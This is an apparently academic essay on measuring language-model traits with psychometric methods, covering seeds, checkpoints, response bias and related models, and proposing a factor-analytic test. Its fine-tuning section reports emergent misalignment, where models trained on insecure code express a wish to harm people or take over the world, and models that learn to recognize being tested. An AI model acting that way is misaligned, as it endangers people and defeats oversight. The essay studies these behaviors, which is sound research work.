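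In two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, prediction error suddenly spiked and accuracy ended up well below that of the other eight runs of that size. Statistics of their weights had become unusual long before their scores did. A researcher whose only run was one of these two might have blamed the training recipe for its poor results.

Gender bias, such as a preference for male words, was the closest thing to a disposition that the study measured. Bias scores varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests rather than real differences between the runs. Giving each run a second set of similar questions would help to distinguish between these explanations.

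Sellam and colleagues released an earlier collection, the MultiBERTs, in 2022. It contains 25 finished runs of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. With ten runs, a correlation between two behaviors has to reach about .63 to be statistically significant, but with 25 it only has to reach .40. None of these models has been trained as an assistant, so a conversational test of sycophancy would not suit them.

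### Fine-tuning that changes many behaviors at once

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can more easily train copies of one checkpoint on different data. The most discussed result of these experiments is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When they asked the model about other subjects, it expressed willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world.

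Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, so that any difference between the copies would come from the insecure content rather than from further training in general. The models then completed 240 sentences in eight categories, including deception, power-seeking and violence, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

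In GPT-4o, misalignment increased on all six tests, by 23 percentage points on deception and 13 on the sentence completions. Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, the biggest assistants from the two largest families, showed a significant effect with both random seeds. Three other models showed it with only one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the copies differed by a nonsignificant 0.99 points with one seed and a significant 2.06 with the other. This may mean that behaviors change together in some runs and not in others, or only that two runs per model are too few to measure the effect precisely.

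Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning show the order in which changes appeared. In the seven model-and-seed combinations where misalignment appeared, the model had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment. That checkpoint was at step 8 of 40 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds, and for Qwen3-235B at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Coding skill and misalignment both increase over the 40 steps, so they would correlate positively, but the correlation would not show that most of the learning came first. The estimated onset is probably somewhat late, because Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference, and a small difference can go undetected.

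Not every undesirable behavior spreads in this way. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that learned from sycophantic examples tended to get better at recognizing that they were being tested, significantly so in three of four, but their misalignment scores rose by less than 5 percentage points.

Unlike a correlation, an intervention also has a direction. Training a model to flatter might make it gamble more, even if training it to gamble left its flattery unchanged. A researcher would have to run both experiments to find out, ideally with several seeds and with control data that differ from the training data only in the behavior.

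### Whether the model before and after is one individual

DeepSeek-V3.1 before and after its training on insecure code counts as two individuals, one descended from the other, if the weights are the individual, and as one individual that has changed if the training run is. The sentence about betrayal gives a practical reason to count two, because the original model's behavior would be a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's.

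Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found evidence of continuity inside a model across its training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they had it continue descriptions of characters with each trait or its opposite, and derived the directions from those continuations. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Steering the finished assistant with these early directions still strengthened the corresponding traits in its replies.

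The directions changed during pretraining, however. The cosine similarity between the earliest usable directions and those at the end of pretraining was about 0.3, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions score close to 0. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

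Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training brings out characters that pretraining has already formed. Their experiment shows that the finished model can still express these traits when a researcher pushes it toward them. But a model can keep this capacity even if its normal behavior changes greatly, and a shared capacity does not make the pretrained and finished models the same individual.

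When a statistical study compares a model before and after training, it matters more that the test measures the same thing both times (measurement equivalence) than whether the model counts as the same individual. Without measurement equivalence, a rise in a sycophancy score may partly reflect a change in what the test measures.

### Psychological tests given to checkpoints

Psychological studies of language models have mostly used finished models. *CogLM* (2024), a test based on Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops, left the study of training stages to future work. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared Big Five profiles before and after alignment training. After the training, scores tended to vary less, and they were higher for openness and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism.

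In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions about contested subjects, such as immigration and abortion, to checkpoints saved during the post-training of four Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. The probability was already close to its peak after 9 percent of the steps.

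Bhatia and colleagues describe the effects of later preference training with a standard data set as minimal, but some were not small. Under one method, the average probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by .27. Still, the early leveling off suggests that parts of post-training may be locally stationary for some behaviors. Using checkpoints from such a period would avoid the problem of nonstationarity, but the checkpoints would differ very little, and most of the variation in their scores would come from random draws. A researcher would need many runs per checkpoint to find any correlation that remained.

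The closest thing to a psychological test battery for checkpoints is the set of 48 items in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026). The items form two scales. Scale A covers claims that developers might consider unsafe, such as feeling distress or losing control, and scale B covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The researchers gave the items to 206 open models, including 23 checkpoints from intermediate stages of post-training, and compared 67 models before and after post-training.

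Scores on scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on scale A rose by an average of only .04, but some pairs showed large increases and others large decreases. In one Qwen model, agreement with the scale A items fell from .47 to .08 after post-training, although the assistant still agreed with them much more often when it answered as a typical person.

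Plisiecki and colleagues also used their 67 pairs to test whether the two changes go together. Models whose scale B score rose more than average also tended to show a larger rise on scale A, but the correlation was only .26. It fell to −.03 after they adjusted for changes in how readily each model agreed with statements of any kind. Correlating changes across pairs avoids the problem of two rising curves, because a rise that is the same in every pair does not affect the correlation. However, the result concerns differences between training runs, so it does not show whether the two scores rise and fall together at successive steps within one run.

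The measurements before and after post-training are not fully comparable. Base models could answer only with a number on the scale, while assistants received the questions in their usual chat format, so the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the format. Plisiecki and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that the loadings were equal before and after post-training. The loadings differed mainly on scale A and were stable on scale B. They take this to mean that the rise on scale B is based on comparable measurements, but equal loadings alone cannot establish that, because the intercepts may have changed.

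On one account, post-training installs the warm self-description, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that post-training only draws out existing characters. The two findings are compatible if pretraining makes a warm character available among many others and post-training makes it the one that normally answers.

A true P-technique study of training would give the same battery to dozens of checkpoints from a single run. No published study seems to have done this. Each model family that Plisiecki and colleagues tested has only a few post-training stages, which are enough to show a change but too few to estimate a correlation within a run.

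### Product names, updates and routing

People who use a model through a company's servers may be comparing checkpoints without knowing it. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that their answers to the same questions differed considerably. Someone who tested "GPT-4" throughout that spring could have combined results from two sets of weights.

More recent evidence is partly reassuring. In July 2026, Plisiecki and colleagues repeated questions they had put to 50 models about eight months earlier. For the 41 models still available, the old and new scores correlated at .93 on both scales. Single items correlated at only .56, but two copies of the same item in the original study had correlated at .53, so the passage of time seems to have added little random variation.

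A correlation of .93 shows that the models kept nearly the same order, but all of them could have shifted equally, and a few could have changed a lot. The nine missing models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the most negative correlation between stated intention and sycophancy in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. If researchers can no longer run that version, they can't find out whether the result was a stable feature of the model.

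A product name can also cover several models at once, if the service routes requests between a fast model and a slower one. Suppose the slower model is less sycophantic and takes fewer risks, and neither behavior varies with the prompt within either model. Sycophancy and risk-taking will still correlate positively across prompts if the service sends both tests to the slower model whenever their shared system prompt is complicated. The correlation accurately describes the service, but it doesn't exist within either model.

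Dated versions reduce these problems. "GPT-4o-2024-08-06", the version Schreiber and Goldstein used, identifies the model much more precisely than "GPT-4o". Lin recommends recording the provider, version, settings and date of every query, and keeping the exact prompts and raw outputs. A dated name still doesn't guarantee that the company's software or hidden instructions stay the same. With open weights, researchers can keep the files and run them on known software.

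A researcher can detect many of the remaining changes by repeating a set of anchor questions, word for word, at the beginning and end of every session. Suppose there are 200 anchor questions, the researcher asks each ten times per session, and the model flatters in 30 percent of its answers. The difference between two sessions then has a standard error of at most √(2 × .3 × .7/2,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so a change of 3 points would be noticeable. The anchors should also cover risk-taking, because an update can change one behavior without changing the other.

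Sometimes a company offers the old and new versions at the same time for a while. The researcher can then run the whole set of tests on both and check whether the loadings and intercepts match before combining their records. If they don't match, it is safer to analyze the versions as separate individuals.

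## Surveys that treat each model as one individual

If each version of a model counts as a separate individual, researchers can use R-technique on models as psychologists use it on people. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, treated the models on a public ranking as test-takers. He noted that the statistics require many test-takers, so a developer with a single custom model cannot use them. Several surveys from 2026 apply the same approach to personality and self-description. Their results describe differences between models, but readers can easily mistake them for descriptions of what happens within each model.

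### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects from anxiety and mindfulness to religion and politics. (Plisiecki also led the separate study that gave 48 items to checkpoints.) The researchers sent each item in a separate request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items by the questionnaire's first factor or component, then ran a principal component analysis on the 50-by-45 table of scores. This analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the next such sum, and so on.

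The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance and the second for 12.0 percent. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, the first component would account for roughly 8 percent by chance. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires had correlations with the first component above .5 in absolute value. Two models may therefore differ on an empathy questionnaire and on a mindfulness questionnaire for the same reason.

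The 47.1 percent figure describes the 45 questionnaire scores, not the 1,354 separate items. The scoring method may also have raised it, because a questionnaire's first factor tends to pick up whatever affects most of its items. A habit that affects answers on every questionnaire will therefore be prominent in all 45 scores.

Plisiecki and colleagues could check how repeatable the answers were because some items happened to appear twice. Three items were repeated with identical prompts, and the two answers matched in 70.5 percent of the 139 usable pairs and correlated at .55. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale. Across models, the average answer to these items in one questionnaire correlated at .915 with the average in the other. A single answer is therefore rather noisy, but an average over a few dozen items puts the models in nearly the same order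 each time.

Plisiecki and colleagues call the first component the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. When they told the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61 percent. They then scored each model mainly on the items where disagreement had fallen most, and these scores correlated with the component at .864. Three psychology students rated 289 items on six properties of their meaning. Items about inner life tended to correlate more positively with the component, and items that make a person look good more negatively. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1 percent of these differences between items.

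A general tendency to agree may account for some of the rest. Models at the high end of the component gave higher answers to statements as different as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" and one about being friends with colleagues. The ten strongest negative correlations, which include items about impulsiveness and worry, may partly reflect the same tendency despite their sign. Seven of them come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, whose standard form runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the models received the scale in that order, low numbers on these seven items also mean agreement.

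### A test with forward and reverse items

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that differences between models come mostly from such habits. They define response bias as a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one labeled option, whatever the item is about. Their test uses pairs of opposite items. For neuroticism, a forward item is "I worry about things" and a reverse item is "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent with a strong bias toward agreement agrees with both.

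In their model, the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(θᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the trait, *b*ᵢ is the bias and εᵢⱼ is everything else. The keying *k*ⱼ is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. A respondent's expected average is therefore θᵢ + *b*ᵢ on the forward items and 2*m* − θᵢ + *b*ᵢ on the reverse items, before any reversal of the scores. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so across respondents

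covariance of the two averages = variance of the bias − variance of the trait

A positive correlation between the averages means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait.

The same arithmetic gives estimates for a single model. Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference is 0.3, so its neuroticism is 3.3, only slightly above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 3.7, so its bias is 0.7. On a questionnaire with only forward items, the model would have scored 4.0 and looked clearly neurotic.

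Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, 46 of them open, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The ranges in the table cover the five traits.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages | −.82 to −.69 | .61 to .81 |
| Share of variance between respondents due to bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |

The two rows are almost the same result in different forms. If trait and bias are unrelated and the averages contain little noise, the share due to bias is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation in the first row. For neuroticism, this gives 84 percent for the models (*r* = .68) and 9 percent for humans (*r* = −.82).

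The same problem arises outside personality questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues also studied 24 measures of risk preference, some of which ask for choices between gambles. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear risk-seeking. If the flattering reply in a sycophancy test is also always option B, sycophancy and risk-taking scores will correlate across models because some models choose B more often than others. Meyer and colleagues report that a measure's apparent reliability in models depended almost entirely on its share of items where the trait and the bias favor opposite answers. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of a trait unless the test balances these items with ones where the trait and the bias favor the same answer.

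The size of the effect probably depends on which models are in the survey. Five of the 56 gave the same answer to every item, though the correlations were still .55 to .74 without them. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion weights, larger models were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models showed weaker positive correlations, but ten are too few to establish how much weaker. A survey of only the newest large models might find a smaller share of bias.

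Even if bias accounts for a large share of the differences between models, that also doesn't prove that models lack traits. If training made every model equally conscientious, the trait would have zero variance and bias would account for all the differences. But the trait estimates would then cluster at a high level of conscientiousness, and Meyer and colleagues found them near the midpoint for every trait.

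### Items written for language models

One possible remedy is to stop using questionnaires written for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 statements about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. About half the statements were reversed. He gave all 240 to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each at a temperature of 1, with every statement in a new conversation.

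The first 15 runs of each model gave 25 × 15 = 375 rows of data. Treating these as 375 respondents would have been pseudoreplication, so Contreras gave each row a weight of 1/15, which makes every model count once. The factor analysis kept 100 of the 240 items, in five factors:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them)
- deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgment)
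- guardedness (refusing doubtful requests)
- boldness (being original and opinionated)
- verbosity (adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help)

Contreras repeated the analysis on the other 15 runs and found nearly the same loadings, with a Tucker's coefficient of at least .957 for every factor. Both halves contain the same 25 models, and factor scores from the two halves correlated at .965 or more across models, so the second analysis used almost the same numbers as the first. The agreement shows that 15 runs are enough to measure these models. Contreras treats it as evidence that the factors would generalize to new models, but a different set of models could give different factors.

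A better check was to leave out each developer in turn. In 13 of the 17 analyses, every factor kept a coefficient of at least .90. Leaving out OpenAI's four models caused the largest change, reducing the coefficient for verbosity to .611. GPT-5.4 Nano may be responsible, since it scored 3.7 standard deviations below average on verbosity, while the other three OpenAI models scored close to one another and slightly above average.

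Even with suitable items, the models' self-descriptions were nearly unrelated to their behavior. Contreras had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests, and the average correlation between self-descriptions and these ratings was .09. For guardedness, it was −.14. Contreras also wrote 60 items in which the model chooses between four replies to a scenario. The models' scores on these items were nearly unrelated to their self-description scores on the same intended dimensions, with an average correlation of −.07. Factors from such a survey may therefore apply only to the question format used.

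### Bias and idiosyncrasy in word ratings

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, look for differences that bias cannot explain. They had ten open models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they split the rating of word *i* by model *j* on repetition *k* into parts:

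*y*ᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

The overall average is μ, and the models' consensus about the word is τᵢ. The bias βⱼ is a model's tendency to rate all words high or low. The idiosyncrasy ιᵢⱼ is what remains constant when the same model rates the same word again, and εᵢⱼₖ is random variation between repetitions. For example, suppose the models on average give "funeral" a 2 for pleasantness, and one model rates all words half a point too high. That model should give it 2.5. If it averages 3.5, its idiosyncrasy for "funeral" is 1.

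Consensus accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance on average and idiosyncrasy for 16.9 percent. Bias and random variation made up the remaining 51 percent. Idiosyncrasy's share ranged from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. Its estimated share was less than 0.033 percent when the same analysis was run on simulated data without idiosyncrasy.

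The equation removes only one kind of bias, a constant shift. Two models might order all the words identically while one uses the whole scale and the other stays near the middle, and this difference would remain in the results as idiosyncrasy. Such differences in scale use are unlikely to explain all of the idiosyncrasy, according to a second analysis. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's idiosyncrasies on one scale, word by word, from its idiosyncrasies on the other 13, and then from other models' idiosyncrasies. A model's own idiosyncrasies explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as those of other models. If models differed only in how much of the scale they used, their idiosyncrasies would be stretched versions of one another. A regression can undo stretching, so other models' idiosyncrasies should have predicted about equally well.

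These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues. In the forward-and-reverse model, a steady opinion about one particular item is neither trait nor bias and falls into εᵢⱼ, so a language model can have thousands of stable peculiarities and still show almost no broad trait. Also, Meyer and colleagues' percentages are shares of the variance between models alone, whereas the 16.9 percent is a share of all the variance in the ratings, including differences between words.

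The second analysis also comes close to P-technique. The model is the individual, words are the occasions and the 14 scales are the variables, and departures on different scales are related within a model. But the analysis doesn't test whether the loadings are equal across models. Such a test would estimate the regression weights in one model, apply them to another model's idiosyncrasies, and measure how much accuracy is lost.

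### Distances between runs, models and families

Another way to look for individuality is to compare distances between runs of one model with distances between models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (September 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Repeated runs of one model were much more alike than different models were. Changing the language moved a model's profile further than repeating the run did, though the model usually remained recognizable.

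The runs in one language differ only in their random draws, and averaging each profile over many items reduces the effect of those draws. Small distances between runs therefore show mainly that the researchers measured each profile precisely. Language had larger effects, including on whether the models answered at all. Kimi-K2 gave no usable answer to 34.06 percent of the items in English, compared with 6.45 percent in Chinese. The distances compare only the levels of the scores, so two models could have identical profiles even if two scores rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in the other.

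The same study shows that families differ in how alike their members are. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most similar pair, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were far apart. Plisiecki and colleagues also found a wide gap within a family. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on their first component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a difference of nearly two thirds of the full range across the 50 models.

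### Why fifty models are fewer than fifty individuals

Psychologists usually recruit people who don't know one another. Contreras acknowledges that his models are not independent in this way, because models of different sizes from one developer share training data and post-training methods. Models from different companies can also resemble one another, since companies train on much of the same public text. Some developers also train one model on another's output, which is called distillation. The trained model may then acquire the other model's habits along with its skills, and the public often doesn't know which model was trained on which.

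The effect on the sample size can be estimated. Suppose that two models from one developer correlate at ρₐ on sycophancy and at ρᵦ on risk-taking. For testing whether the two behaviors are related, *N* models from developers with *n*₁, *n*₂, … models each count as about

*N*² / (*N* + ρₐρᵦ Σ *n*(*n* − 1))

independent ones. Contreras's 25 models include four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one from each of 13 others, so the sum is 12 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 26. If both correlations are .7, the 25 models count as about 17.

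Distillation can have a much larger effect. In an invented case, ten models are distilled from one teacher and ten from another. The first group scores 1 point above the overall average on both sycophancy and risk-taking, and the second group scores 1 point below. Within each group, the two behaviors are unrelated and each has a variance of 0.25. Across all 20 models, the two behaviors correlate at 1/1.25 = .8, which looks highly significant. But the correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two teachers' students, and by the formula above the 20 models count as about 3 independent ones.

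Similarly, most of the apparent relation between responsiveness and deference in Contreras's published scores comes from one company's models. The two dimensions correlate at .43 across all 25 models, but only at about .13 when recalculated without the three Claude models, which score between 1.4 and 1.7 standard deviations above average on both.

Traits that all models share, by contrast, disappear from the results. If shared training text made every model equally sycophantic, sycophancy could not correlate with anything across models, even if it varied a great deal within each one.

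Dependence also affects the assumption of equal loadings. R-technique estimates one table of loadings for the whole sample. If the tests correlate differently in different families, that table is a compromise weighted toward the developers with the most models in the survey. A peculiarity of one family can even appear as a factor. Equal loadings in a teacher and its student are weak evidence for equal loadings in models generally, because they may only show that the student learned from the teacher.

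### From many models to one

Contreras's data show that stable scores imply little about the structure within a model. Each model's scores hardly changed between the two halves of the runs, and five factors described the differences between models. But each item had its own conversation, with the same instructions every time, so the answers within any one model were independent of each other. As the law of total covariance implies, a factor analysis of one model's 30 runs would find only noise.

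Consistent with this, the five factors barely changed (Tucker's coefficient was at least .990) when Contreras refit them after replacing each model's 15 runs with a single average per item. Averaging removes all variation within models, so that variation had contributed little or nothing to the factors.

The factors are missing because of the survey's design, so their absence isn't a finding about the models. Each model's answers might well vary together across system prompts, but we can't predict how from the survey. For example, self-described responsiveness and boldness correlate at −.63 across the 25 models. If one of these models were tested under many system prompts, those that call for an enthusiastic creative partner could raise both scores, and those that call for a terse clerk could lower both. The correlation within that model would then be positive.

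More runs cannot resolve this, because they only make each model's average more precise. In the factor model's notation, a survey measures the averages μᵢ and how they vary across models. The loadings Λᵢ describe how one model's scores vary around its own average, and a model could have the same μᵢ with entirely different loadings. For the running question, a correlation of .4 across 50 models means that the more sycophantic models tend to take more risks. It does not estimate how risk-taking changes when one of those models becomes more sycophantic than usual.

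### A direct test

To find out whether the factors match, a researcher has to measure both kinds of variation with the same battery. Prompts are the most practical occasions, because every model can receive the same ones. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose a battery that scores behavior as well as self-description. Reverse half the items and shuffle the labels of the options.
2. Draw 200 system prompts at random from a defined set, such as those that real services use. Give the same 200 to 40 models from as many unrelated developers as possible.
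3. Ask every item in a separate call with a new seed, at a constant temperature, and ask it twice.
4. For each model, average the repeated answers for each prompt, subtract the model's overall average on each test, and factor-analyze what remains. This gives 40 tables of within-model loadings.
5. Factor-analyze the 40 models' overall averages, which gives the between-model loadings.
6. Check whether the within-model loadings are equal across models, by comparing the fit of a version that sets them equal with one that leaves them free. If they are equal, check whether the between-model loadings match them too.

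With 40 items, the test needs 40 × 200 × 40 × 2 = 640,000 calls. This is about two and a half times the number of responses Contreras collected, and less than 1 percent of the number of ratings in *Machine individuality*.

| Within-model loadings | Between-model loadings | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all models | The same | Factors from surveys also describe how one model varies over these prompts |
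| Equal in all models | Different | The models vary along common dimensions that surveys of averages miss |
| Different | Whatever they are | Each model needs its own analysis |

Loadings within models could be equal just because the prompts affect every model in the same way, so the researcher should repeat the comparison after subtracting each prompt's average over all the models. If the loadings are still equal, the models are also similar in how they differ from that average.

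The between-model part of the test is much less precise than the within-model part. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about .07 over 200 prompts but about .16 over 40 independent models, and the error is larger if some of the models are related. The test could therefore show fairly clearly whether models share a structure, but it would detect only large differences between that structure and the one found in surveys. Detecting smaller differences would require more unrelated models rather than more prompts, and few companies train large models from scratch.

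Some of the work can start with existing data. Kocielnik and colleagues separated within-model from between-model relations for pairs of measures, but with only 11 models and very few distinct prompts. Kriegmair and Wulff have 14 scores for each of more than 100,000 words in every model, enough to estimate each model's loadings over words very precisely and compare them. However, those loadings would concern judgments about words, which may be organized quite differently from sycophancy and risk-taking. Their ten models are also too few for a useful between-model factor analysis.
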